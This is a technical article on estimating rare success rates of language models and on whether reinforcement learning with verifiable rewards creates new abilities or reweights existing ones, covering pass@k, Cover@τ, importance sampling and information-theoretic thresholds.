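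Their own method fits a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, directly to the hit counts. It also gives each new sample to the problem with the fewest successes, breaking ties in favor of the problem with the fewest attempts. In one synthetic test with 64 problems and only 256 samples in total, the forecast for k = 1,000 had a typical error of 0.2 percentage points, compared with 17 for the older distribution-fitting method. The test favored the new method because the true rates came from a uniform distribution, which is itself a beta distribution. On real mathematics, programming and jailbreaking data, its forecasts were still closer to the 10,000-sample results than those of the older methods.

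A fitted beta distribution can't settle whether a model would eventually succeed, because it gives no problem a success rate of exactly zero. Eventual success is therefore built in, and the forecast always tends to 100% coverage as k grows. Kazdan and colleagues illustrate this with a set of problems in which half have a success rate of 30% and half have a rate of zero. With too few samples on the second half, the method can't distinguish impossible problems from hard ones, and its forecasts are too high. The researchers also tried adding to the distribution a group of problems with a rate of exactly zero, but with 10,000 samples per problem as the ground truth, they could not check rates much below one in 10,000.

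Singh and Singh tested beta forecasts from 64 samples per problem. On MATH, the predicted failure rates at k = 1,000 were 33% and 43% too high. On GSM8K, the predicted rate was 0.001%, about 200 times too low, because a smooth distribution fitted to 127 problems did not capture the one problem that caused nearly all the remaining failure. The model solved that problem 13 times in 10,000 and every other problem more than 20% of the time.

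*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates across prompts instead of samples. It measures how likely each of 100 to 1,000 prompts is to produce a behavior, then uses the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest among as many as 90,000 prompts. The method transforms each probability p into −log(−log p). The highest transformed value should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so the method fits a line and extends it.

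They tested it on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and their base models. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts missed by far more. A simpler log-normal forecast was off by a factor of about 250. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which can be far below the rate of the behavior. The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts.

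### Estimating a small rate without waiting for hits

Some newer methods try to measure small rates more cheaply. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful responses more often, sample from this altered model, and correct for the change. If P(x) is the original model's probability for response x and Q(x) is the altered model's, the estimate from n samples is

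(1/n) Σ h(x)·P(x)/Q(x),

where h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. A harmful response that the altered model is 1,000 times more likely to write counts as one-thousandth of a hit.

With 500 samples, the method can estimate rates around one in 10,000, whereas direct sampling with the same number of samples would find nothing 95% of the time. Across five instruction-tuned models, the estimates generally agreed with results from 10,000 direct samples.

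The method depends on the altered model producing the behavior in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the altered model rarely writes some of the responses that matter, the weights on those responses become huge and the estimate can collapse. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids a second model by sampling only from the original and periodically moving the sampling budget toward partial responses that look likely to reach the target.

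In principle, an RLVR model could serve as the altered model for estimating how often its base model solves a problem, but long chains of thought would make this difficult. If the base model gives each token of a 5,000-token solution 99.9% of the probability that the RLVR model gives it, the weight for the whole solution is below 1%, and small differences between solutions would change that weight a great deal.

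### What 1,024 failures support

*MATH-Beyond* is a benchmark of problems that open models miss even in large numbers of attempts. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) started with 53,682 competition-style problems and kept those with whole-number answers that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-7B missed 16 times in a row. From a random portion of these, they kept the problems for which a stronger model reproduced the reference answer. They then ran 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters on the remaining problems, with 1,024 samples per problem. The final set has 181 problems that at least one model missed every time. For 41 of these, all 11 models that the paper calls base models missed every time, though two of the 11 had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

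If a model fails 1,024 times on a problem chosen in advance, its success rate on that problem is below 0.29% with 95% confidence. This bound applies to the settings used, which were top-p 0.95, usually temperature 0.6, and a limit of 2,048 to 32,768 tokens depending on the model. The failures don't show that the problems are "unsolvable", the word the paper sometimes uses. Choosing problems because a model failed on them also weakens the bound. A model with a 0.3% success rate on each of 184 candidate problems would still fail all 1,024 attempts on about eight of them by chance.

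This matters for the benchmark's main measure, the expansion rate, which is the share of problems a starting model missed that its trained version solves. The measure counts the starting model's score on those problems as zero, but the same model could solve some of them in a second run. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report an expansion rate of 7.8% for the first version of Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B. An unchanged starting model with a success rate of 0.008% on every problem would score the same. The paper advises users to run the starting model again before training, and that run is the right baseline.

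The paper's counts of missed problems also make it possible to work out how many of the 181 problems each trained model lost:

| Starting model | Trained model | Training | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Nemotron 1.5B, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 9 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Nemotron 1.5B, version 2 | Reinforcement learning | 11 | 38 |
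| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | DeepScaleR 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 6 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | Skywork-OR1 7B | Reinforcement learning | 21 | 25 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B | Learning from a stronger model | 66 | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B | Learning from a stronger model | 77 | 13 |

Skywork lost slightly more problems than it gained, which is about what two runs of one model might produce on problems it rarely solves, though Mayilvahanan and colleagues call its expansion rate of 21% "more promising". The three smaller models lost far more problems than they gained, in line with the narrowing that Yue and colleagues reported. The two Qwen3 models had large net gains, and chance is a poor explanation for differences that large. The 1,024-sample test can therefore detect a big change in rates, even though it can't show that any rate was zero.

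### What a rate claim must state

A claim that a base model shows a behavior at some rate needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the measurement and get a comparable number:

- The prompts, word for word, with any template or worked examples, and how the researchers chose them. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the rate of harmful responses by several orders of magnitude.
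- The sampling settings, including temperature, truncation and the length limit, along with the exact version of the model.
- The number of samples for each prompt, and whether the researchers fixed it in advance. Sampling until the first hit and then stopping makes the observed rate too high on average.
- The number of hits for each prompt, including the zeros. An average over prompts can hide one that accounts for nearly all the hits.
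- A 95% interval for each rate. Any forecast beyond the samples drawn should appear separately, with its assumptions and its error on data held back from the fit.
- The acceptance rule, including how the checker finds the final answer and whether the reasoning must also be sound. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found checkers that read only the first answer in a response, so they rejected a model that wrote 20 and then corrected it to 25.

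For one problem, a complete claim might be: "We fixed the number of samples at 1,024 in advance. With the attached prompt, temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and a limit of 16,384 tokens, the base model gave the right final answer in 3 samples, a rate of 0.29% (95% interval 0.06% to 0.85%). Two of the three solutions were sound."

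## Set a minimum frequency

If a base model gives 3 correct answers in 1,024 samples, whether we say it can solve the problem depends on the success rate we require. The simplest proposal is to require a fixed minimum rate instead of any rate above zero. Papers published since 2025 have used minimums ranging from about one success in 500 samples to four in five.

### Why one success is not an ability

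Philosophers have long argued that a person can do something once without having the ability to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes Anthony Kenny's example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull's-eye once in a lifetime and can't repeat it. In the standard logic of possibility, whatever happens is possible. If having an ability only meant that success was possible, that one throw would prove that the player had the ability to hit the bull's-eye. Kenny thought it didn't prove this, and concluded that ability is not a kind of possibility. The existence claim about base models relies on the inference that Kenny rejected, because it counts a single hit, or just a probability above zero, as enough.

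The player was able to hit the bull's-eye in a weaker sense of "able", which Alfred Mele calls simple ability. He contrasts it with intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die has only the simple ability to do so. One correct response shows that a base model has simple ability, but the dispute over RLVR is about something closer to control.

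Romy Jaster's "success view" defines control in terms of frequency. It holds that a person has an ability if they succeed in a "sufficiently high proportion" of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. The proportion can be below 100%, since a good golfer who misses an easy putt still has the ability to make it. For a language model, the relevant situations are the prompts and sampling settings, and the proportion is the per-sample rate p.

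It is less clear what should replace intention. Philosophers who have adapted this approach to language models ask whether the output is best explained as an attempt at the task. If a model answers "12" when asked for 5 + 7, its answer should change when the 7 becomes an 8 and stay the same when the question is reworded. A model that repeats a memorized answer fails the first test, and one that guesses at random usually fails the second. These philosophers also let the evaluator look for favorable conditions, so a model counts as having the ability if it succeeds reliably under some prompt and sampling settings. A low success rate under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the ability is missing, as Lin and colleagues' comparison of prompt templates showed.

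The success view doesn't say what proportion is high enough. Anyone who wants to apply it to a model has to choose a number.

### Cover@τ

Dragoi and colleagues leave the number as an adjustable threshold, τ. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a fraction τ of its responses. With T problems, where problem i has per-sample rate p_i,

Cover@τ = (number of problems with p_i ≥ τ) / T.

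At τ = 0.2, a problem counts if the model solves it at least one time in five. In the first of the two problem sets used earlier to explain pass@2, the model solves each problem half the time. In the second, it always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Pass@1 is 50% for both sets, but Cover@0.2 is 100% for the first and 50% for the second. Cover@0.8 is 0% for the first and still 50% for the second.

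The measure also has an exact relationship to pass@k. For a single problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is zero at p = 0, and its derivative at τ is k(1 − τ)^(k−1), so

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫₀^p k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ.

The integral gives each threshold τ a weight and adds up the weights of all the thresholds the problem meets, which are those from 0 to p. To get pass@k, we average over the problems. The share of problems that meet threshold τ is Cover@τ, so

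pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ.

The weights add up to 1 and form a probability distribution called Beta(1, k). Pass@k is therefore a weighted average of Cover@τ. At k = 1, every threshold has equal weight, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As k grows, the weight moves toward zero:

| Samples (k) | Average threshold, 1/(k + 1) | 95% of the weight is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
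| 16 | 5.9% | 17% |
| 128 | 0.78% | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.098% | 0.29% |
| 8,192 | 0.012% | 0.037% |

At k = 1,024, a problem that a model solves on 1% of attempts adds almost as much to its pass@k score as one it solves on 99%. As k grows without limit, pass@k approaches the share of problems that the model has any chance of solving, so it tests only the existence claim.

Dragoi and colleagues also prove that if one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k is at least as high at every k. So if two pass@k curves cross, the Cover@τ curves must cross too. The crossover Yue and colleagues found therefore means the base model solved more problems at some low minimum rate, while the RLVR model solved more at some higher one.

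### What happens when the minimum rises

Dragoi and colleagues tested the measure on OMEGA, a collection of generated math problems. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a base model, with several reinforcement learning algorithms. On a probability task with only 30 possible answers, the original model's pass@8,192 was 100%, but its Cover@τ was already much lower at τ = 0.2.

A second test set contained probability problems that differed from the training problems. With many samples, the starting model solved clearly more of these than the trained models did. It also did well on Cover@τ for thresholds below 1%, but its coverage fell sharply by τ = 0.025. Its advantage at large k therefore came mostly from problems it solved less than one time in 40.

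The table gives percentages averaged over five OMEGA tasks, again using problems that differed from those in training:

| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| GSPO | 18.0 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| PPO | 18.4 | 22.7 | 13.7 |
| KL-Cov | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |

The starting model solved 15% of the problems at least one time in five, but only 1% at least four times in five. KL-Cov, an algorithm designed to keep a model exploring during training, led at both thresholds. GRPO and GSPO had nearly the same pass@1, but GRPO was ahead at the lower threshold and GSPO at the higher one.

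Cover@τ is easier to estimate than coverage at large k when τ is fairly high. With 128 samples, the standard error of a 20% success rate is about 3.5 points, so if τ is 20%, only problems with success rates close to 20% are likely to be misclassified.

A threshold doesn't remove every lucky answer, though. Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge that Cover@τ checks only the final answer, and they suggest combining it with a check of the reasoning. Without that check, the measure excludes lucky answers only on problems where they occur at a rate below τ.

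### Access within a sampling budget

Wu and colleagues define a similar minimum, which they call a resolution, ε. A question is accessible to a model if the model's per-sample success rate on it is above ε under the chosen temperature and truncation. Under this definition, training can expand what a model can do even if it only reweights responses the model could already give. This was impossible under Zhai and colleagues' definition of capability at unlimited k.

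Suppose training multiplies the weight of every correct response by w and leaves the weight of incorrect responses unchanged. If the success rate was c before training, it becomes

wc / (1 − c + wc).

With c = 0.5% and w = 22, the new rate is about 10%. For any ε between 0.5% and 10%, the question has become accessible. When w is greater than 1, this reweighting can only raise success rates, so in theory training should never make a question inaccessible.

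Wu and colleagues drew a fixed number of samples per question instead of choosing a value of ε, and counted a question as solved if any response was correct. This makes the cutoff gradual. With 8,192 samples, a question with a success rate of 0.1% counts as solved almost every time, one with 0.01% counts 56% of the time, and one with 0.001% counts 8% of the time.

They then compared each starting model with its trained version and sorted the questions into four categories. They call a question preservation if both models solve it, expansion if only the trained model does, shrinkage if only the starting model does, and out of support if neither does. The counts cover mathematics, science, programming, logic and factual questions, except for OLMo-2-1B, which they tested only on mathematics:

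| Trained model | Preservation | Expansion | Shrinkage | Out of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every trained model lost more questions than it gained. Two runs of the same model would gain and lose about equally on average. ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained 48 and lost 175, and chance would practically never produce a split that uneven. Its MATH-Beyond counts, given earlier, had nearly the same ratio. Phi-4-reasoning-plus gained 16 and lost 23, which could easily be chance.

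None of the starting models in the table is a base model, but Wu and colleagues also report a smaller comparison that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra pretraining on mathematics. They trained it on the same problems using either reinforcement learning with DAPO or supervised fine-tuning, and drew 256 samples per question. On OlympiadBench, a set of 675 competition problems, reinforcement learning gained 25 questions and lost 61, while supervised fine-tuning gained 49 and lost 25. So the losses don't seem to be an unavoidable result of further training.

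The four categories can also hide large improvements. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, ProRL was right 96% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model. ProRL's training had included puzzles from the same collection. With 2,048 samples, both models solved every puzzle, so every puzzle counts as preservation.

For the same two models, the measured expansion depends on how many samples the researchers draw. With 32 samples, ProRL solved every puzzle and the starting model solved 80%, so about 20% of the puzzles would count as expansion. With 256 samples, the figure would be about 10%, and with 2,048 it is zero.

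### Dividing the scale into bands

Two papers from 2026 use more than one cutoff. One of them, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), calls a task "null" if the model's success rate is below 2.3%, "feasible" if it is at least 12.5%, and transitional if it is in between. The lower cutoff is the 3/n bound for 128 straight failures. The upper cutoff is an average of one success in eight attempts.

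The names "null" and "feasible" make the two kinds of task sound more different than the numbers support. Wang and colleagues describe success on a null task as effectively a zero-probability event, but a model with a 2% success rate would have a 92% chance of solving the task at least once in 128 attempts. They also say that a feasible task can be solved reliably, but a model with a 12.5% success rate would have only a 66% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts.

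The bands are more useful for describing how an ability might emerge. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem with probability 0.3^5, or 0.24%, so the problem is null. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70% without teaching the model any new kind of step, the model solves the problem 17% of the time, and the problem becomes feasible.

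Wang and colleagues tested this with four invented systems of symbolic algebra, one of which combined the settings of three letter rotors, as in a simplified Enigma machine. They took Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that had already been through post-training, trained them on problems with a single operation, and tested them on problems with two to five. They counted a problem as feasible if a model solved it in at least 16 of 128 attempts. Of the test problems that a starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became feasible after training, with an average success rate of about 60%. An unchanged model would almost never go from no successes to 16 in a second batch of 128, so this is strong evidence that training raised the success rates.

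Whether solving the five-step problem counts as a new capability depends on the cutoff. Wang and colleagues count it as one. But a starting model with a 0.24% success rate would solve the problem at least once in 1,024 samples 92% of the time, so Yue and colleagues' method would usually show that the model could already solve it.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, focuses mainly on success rates that Wang and colleagues would mostly call null. Zhou puts a problem in the "boundary" group if the base model's single-attempt success rate is below 10% but its pass@256 is above 40%. Solving 1 − (1 − p)^256 = 0.4 gives the group's lower limit, a single-attempt success rate of p ≈ 0.2%. Zhou calls problems below that limit "out of reach", those from 10% to 60% "reachable", and those above 60% "solved-easy".

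Zhou treats the base model's rare successes on boundary problems as a real ability that training can destroy. In three runs, Zhou trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and compared it with the original on 3,000 problems. Pass@256 on the boundary problems fell by an average of 39 points, and the trained model failed to solve about 654 of them that the base model had solved. With a modified method that kept the model close to its original behavior on problems the base model rarely solved, that number was about 91.

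The size of the loss is uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. One gives only about 201 lost problems across all groups, which is impossible if 654 boundary problems were lost from the same set. Still, GRPO lost more problems than the modified method in every run and in both tables.

### Four verdicts on a rate of 0.5%

Suppose a base model solves a problem once in every 200 samples, so p = 0.5%. The table shows how each test would classify this case. Each test estimates p from a limited number of samples, so the last column gives the probability of getting the classification shown.

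| Test | Rate required | Verdict at p = 0.5% | Chance of this verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover@0.2 | At least 20% | Not solved | About 100% |
| Wang and colleagues, 128 samples | At least 2.3% to avoid "null" | Null | 53% |
| Zhou, 256 samples | About 0.2% to 10% for "boundary" | Boundary | 72% |
| Wu and colleagues, 8,192 samples | No fixed rate; one hit is enough | Solved | About 100% |

The 53% reflects how Wang and colleagues applied their definition. They counted a problem as null only if all 128 samples failed, and a model with p = 0.5% would have at least one hit 47% of the time. Zhou's lower cutoff has a similar weakness. If we estimate p from 256 samples, one hit gives 0.39%, which is above the 0.2% cutoff, and no hits give zero, so in practice a single hit moves a problem from "out of reach" to "boundary".

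These tests can give different results for the problem even when p is 0.5% in each, because they suit different uses. Cover@0.2 is the most relevant for someone who asks the model a single question, since the answer will almost certainly be wrong. A company that can run thousands of attempts and has a reliable automatic check will almost certainly find a correct answer, so the test used by Wu and colleagues is more relevant there. "The base model could already do it" is misleading if the speaker is thinking of the company and the listener is thinking of the single question.

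### What a fixed number leaves out

One objection is that any particular cutoff is arbitrary. Wang and colleagues derive their lower cutoff from their budget of 128 samples. With 1,024 samples, the same rule would set it at 0.29%, and a problem with p = 0.5% would no longer be null, even though the model would be the same. Zhou acknowledges that the thresholds are "not fundamental constants" and says the results should also hold for nearby cutoffs.

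Reporting Cover@τ for every threshold answers most of this objection, because readers can check whether a conclusion depends on the choice of τ. On OMEGA, KL-Cov was ahead at both thresholds in the table, so its advantage doesn't seem to depend on a convenient cutoff, but the ranking of GRPO and GSPO does depend on which threshold is used.

The more serious problem is that the same success rate can be impressive on one task and worse than guessing on another. On the probability task with 30 possible answers, a uniform guesser succeeds 3.3% of the time and would score 100% on Cover@0.025. A success rate of 0.5% on that task is about one-seventh of the guesser's rate. In the rotor system that Wang and colleagues used, an answer is three letters, so there are 17,576 possibilities and a uniform guesser succeeds about 0.006% of the time. A success rate of 0.5% on that task is 88 times the guesser's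 rate, but it is still in the null range.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another of Kenny's examples that raises the same difficulty. Someone drawing from a face-down deck can pick a card that is either red or black on request, but can't pick specifically a red one or specifically a black one. They will still draw a red card half the time. A minimum of 20% would credit them with the ability to pick red cards, and the minimum would have to be above 50% to match Kenny's view. But a darts player who hits the bull's-eye on 20% of throws would fall below that minimum, even though that rate would be good evidence of skill.

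No single minimum is right for both cards and darts, and the tasks given to language models vary far more. When questions have two answer options, a coin flip passes Cover@0.2 on every one. A base model might write a correct program of several hundred tokens once in 10,000 attempts, which random typing would essentially never do. The model would still fail Cover@0.2, and the definitions from Wang and colleagues and from Zhou would both put the task in their lowest group.

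## Set the threshold by chance and by the training run

A threshold that suits both cards and darts has to change with the task. If we want to know where a behavior came from, we can set the threshold by comparing the base model's rate with the rate of a control that lacks whatever pretraining is supposed to have supplied, and with the number of responses sampled in the later training run. Using these two thresholds is a proposal rather than an established standard, and published work supports some parts of it better than others.

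### Compare the rate with a control

The base model produces the behavior at rate p per sample, and a control produces it at rate p₀. The control can be a guesser who knows only the answer format, an untrained network with the same design, or a model pretrained the same way but without the relevant text. If p is no higher than p₀, the base model's successes are no evidence that pretraining supplied the behavior.

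The two rates can differ by a factor with a thousand digits, so logarithms are easier to handle. In information theory, an outcome of probability p carries log2(1/p) bits of information. Suppose two people have the same long list of a model's samples, and one wants to point the other to a success. At a rate of 1 in 1,024, the first success is on average about 1,024 entries down the list, and ten yes/no answers are enough to single out one entry among 1,024. Selecting the behavior therefore takes 10 bits. At a rate of 10^-9, it takes about 30.

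Getting the behavior from the control costs log2(1/p₀) bits, which we can split:

log2(1/p₀) = log2(p/p₀) + log2(1/p).

The term log2(p/p₀) is the part that pretraining has already paid. The term log2(1/p) is what remains for later training, or for a person sorting through samples, to supply. The table works this out for four hypothetical cases:

| Behavior and rate | Control | Cost under the control | Paid by pretraining | Left to select |
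|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed 200-token solution, 10^-9 | Uniform sampling from 150,000 tokens | 3,440 bits | 3,410 bits | 30 bits |
| Right answer out of 1,000, 0.1% | Uniform guesser | 10 bits | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| Right three-letter answer, 0.5% | Uniform guesser | 14.1 bits | 6.5 bits | 7.6 bits |
| Right answer out of 30, 0.5% | Uniform guesser | 4.9 bits | −2.7 bits | 7.6 bits |

Pretraining has supplied 99% of the bits needed to produce the 200-token solution, even though the solution is too rare to meet any fixed minimum or to show up in an ordinary evaluation. The right answer out of 1,000 appears a million times as often, but pretraining contributed nothing to it. The last two rows express the earlier three-letter and 30-answer examples in bits.

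A negative number means the model produces the behavior less often than chance would. For example, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, a 2026 paper about small sets of add-on weights, reports that random token sequences take about 1,068 bits each to encode under the pretrained model Qwen2.5-0.5B. The reference figure is 704 bits, apparently the number needed for a uniform draw from the same source. Pretraining on real text leaves less probability for random sequences.

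### Fluent nonsense also beats uniform sampling

Uniform sampling is too weak as the only control. Suppose the same base model also writes a particular fluent but wrong 200-token solution with probability 10^-9. The model's advantage over uniform sampling is again 3,410 bits. Most of those bits come from spelling, grammar and mathematical notation, which right and wrong solutions share, so the comparison can't show that pretraining supplied the reasoning.

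The 3,440 bits are also for one exact string, while a behavior can be worded in many ways. If 2^1000 different 200-token responses would count as correct, the figure for hitting any one of them by uniform sampling falls to 2,440 bits. Nobody can count the acceptable wordings of a proof, so its figure is uncertain by far more than the 10 or 30 bits that separate a common behavior from a rare one.

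A more demanding control gives an untrained network the same help as the pretrained one. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) did this in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* while testing the idea that models acquire nearly all their knowledge in pretraining. They define a task's complexity, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with access to the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or extra weights. The information a model holds about the task is the complexity without the model minus the complexity with it, the same kind of subtraction as log2(1/p₀) − log2(1/p).

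The team applied its adaptation methods to a randomly initialized copy of Olmo3-7B and to the pretrained model. On GSM8K, the best score was 1.1% from random weights and 67.6% from pretrained weights, so the training examples alone can't explain the pretrained model's score. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, the corresponding scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. A network without pretraining can apparently learn to satisfy about a quarter of those instructions, perhaps because some, such as avoiding commas, are easy to follow. Crediting pretraining with the full 68.5% would therefore overstate its contribution.

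The program lengths also show how much was left to add. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the pretrained Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Before post-training, the smaller Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. The post-training data included the training sets of both benchmarks, which may explain part of the drop in length. All the lengths are upper limits, since a shorter program may exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled cutoff between small and large programs, so they report the whole curve.

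The most specific control is a second model pretrained on the same text except for the part in question. Tice and colleagues came close to this and found that misaligned choices dropped from 45% to 9%. That is a change of only 2.3 bits, though bits don't measure how much the change matters. This control is expensive, and removing the text may not remove everything that teaches the same behavior.

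### Selecting an answer and learning a skill

Selecting a 1-in-1,024 solution takes 10 bits, but it answers only one problem. Selecting correct answers to 2,000 such problems would take about 20,000 bits and leave the model no better at the next one. A program of 4,358 bits raised the score on a whole benchmark because it changed how the model approached every problem. Needing few bits to select a solution to one problem is therefore weak evidence that little training would produce the general skill.

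Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure the cost of the skill. Before each training example, they record how many bits the current model needs to encode the correct output, which is −log2 of the probability it gives that output. They subtract the average number of bits that the finished model needs for new examples, then add up the differences:

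EDL = Σ (bits before training on example i − average bits on new examples after training).

The total, called excess description length or EDL, estimates how much generally useful information the training put into the model. Suppose two models both start at 10 bits per example and finish at 1. One falls to 1 bit after 20 examples, so its EDL is 20 × 9 = 180 bits. The other improves steadily over 10,000 examples, so its EDL is about 45,000 bits. The first looks like a model that already had the skill and needed a cue.

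Donoway and colleagues support the measure with proofs and toy models. The value it gives depends on the training method, so a slow optimizer could make an old skill look new. They also point out that a latent ability and an absent one can give identical results before training, so a low starting rate p isn't enough to tell them apart.

### Would the training run have met the behavior?

RLVR reinforces only what it samples, so if training amplified a behavior the base model already had, the base model must have produced it often enough for it to appear in the training run.

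Yue and colleagues trained on 2,000 problems, using 128 per step and sampling 8 responses to each. Ten passes through the problems would give 80 responses to each, so a solution with a rate of 0.001 per response would have a 7.7% chance of appearing at least once. Their run had averaged 9.6 passes by the checkpoint at step 150 and 28.8 by the one at step 450.

A habit that could appear on any prompt, such as substituting an answer back into the equation, gets far more chances. At a rate of 0.001, it would appear about once per step. The table assumes that rates stay at their starting values:

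| Starting rate | Chance of seeing one problem's solution by step 150 | Chance by step 450 | Expected appearances of a general habit by step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 54% | 90% | 4,608 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.4% | 21% | 461 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 46 |
| 1 in a million | 0.008% | 0.02% | 0.5 |

So one success in about 1,000 samples makes amplification plausible for a habit, but for the solution to one training problem, it suggests that the run probably never sampled that solution at its original rate. RLVR draws no responses to problems outside its training set, such as those in AIME24, so training can't have found and reinforced their solutions. If the trained model does better on them, the gain must come from habits or knowledge that carried over from other problems.

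The rate in this calculation has to be measured under the training settings. Yue and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0 with a limit of 8,192 tokens during training, but they evaluated at temperature 0.6 with a limit of 16,384. A 10,000-token solution could therefore count toward the base model's coverage even though the training run would have cut it off.

The chance threshold and the training threshold can disagree. A uniform guesser gets AIME-style answers right at a rate of 1 in 1,000, so training at that rate would sample a lucky answer about once per step, but pretraining would not be responsible for it. Pretraining raised the log-probability of the 200-token solution thousands of bits above uniform guessing, yet at a rate of 10^-9, fewer than one in 2,000 such runs would sample it in the 460,800 responses drawn by step 450. If a trained model wrote that solution often, the run must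 have raised its probability before first sampling it.

### One appearance is rarely enough

GRPO compares responses within a group, so a group has no effect if all its responses fail or all succeed. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that with 8 responses per group, training can distinguish only nine levels of success, from 0/8 to 8/8. A problem with a success rate of 0.001 scores 0/8 more than 99% of the time, the same score as an impossible problem.

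The most direct measurement of how many successes a run needs comes from Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on a puzzle game in which they could calculate the right action exactly, then applied reinforcement learning. When the right action was rare, each run learned it everywhere or not at all. The expected number of groups in which the action appears and wins, calculated before training, predicted which runs would learn it. About 35 such groups gave a run even odds of learning the action.

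As an illustration, we can apply that number to the run by Yue and colleagues, which had drawn 57,600 groups of eight by step 450. A habit that won every time it appeared would need a starting rate of about 1 in 13,000 to win in 35 of those groups. If it won only one time in ten, it would need a rate of about 1 in 1,300. These figures may be far off for a 7-billion-parameter model. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested models with up to 85 million parameters and found that model size, learning rate and training method all changed the threshold. The same quantity still predicted success, so a researcher could measure the threshold for a larger model too.

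Sampling more responses per problem should help training find rare solutions. When Yue and colleagues raised the number from 8 to 32, each problem received about 450 responses in 220 steps. A solution with a 0.001 chance per response would then have a 36% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 11% at 8 responses per problem. The trained model's pass@128 was higher than with 8 responses, although the base model still overtook it at large k. This is consistent with the training threshold, but the model's answers may also have narrowed less because the run was shorter.

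### Rates change during training

The obvious objection is that the base model's rate applies only to the first step. Training changes the model, and a solution that was too rare at the start may become common before the run ends. If n_s is the number of relevant responses at step s and p_s is the rate at that step, the chance of at least one appearance is

1 − Π (1 − p_s)^(n_s).

Suppose the probability that a response contains a particular solution starts at 0.001, and progress on other problems doubles it on every pass. With 8 responses per pass, the chance of seeing the solution within ten passes is above 99.9%, compared with 7.7% if the probability stayed constant.

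Real runs show this kind of shift. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning on language models, describes a run that stayed at zero reward for 156 steps because the task was too hard. The same setup began to improve once the team started with easier tasks. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), four training methods earned no reward on a task the base model never solved, even though two ran about five times longer than the others. All four worked when the base model began with about a 20% success rate.

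*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) followed 3,795 training problems that the model had failed eight times out of eight at the start. The model eventually solved about 65% of them at least once. Some of those successes would have happened without any learning. If the model's success rate on a problem stayed at 5%, it would have a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row, and then a 98% chance of at least one success in 80 more attempts. A companion measure of average success reached about 49%, which is harder to explain by repeated sampling alone.

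Training can also make correct reasoning less likely. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves for a simple model that RLVR can get stuck when the base model produces the correct step too rarely. Flawed chains of thought that sometimes reach the right answer then receive enough reward to displace the correct one.

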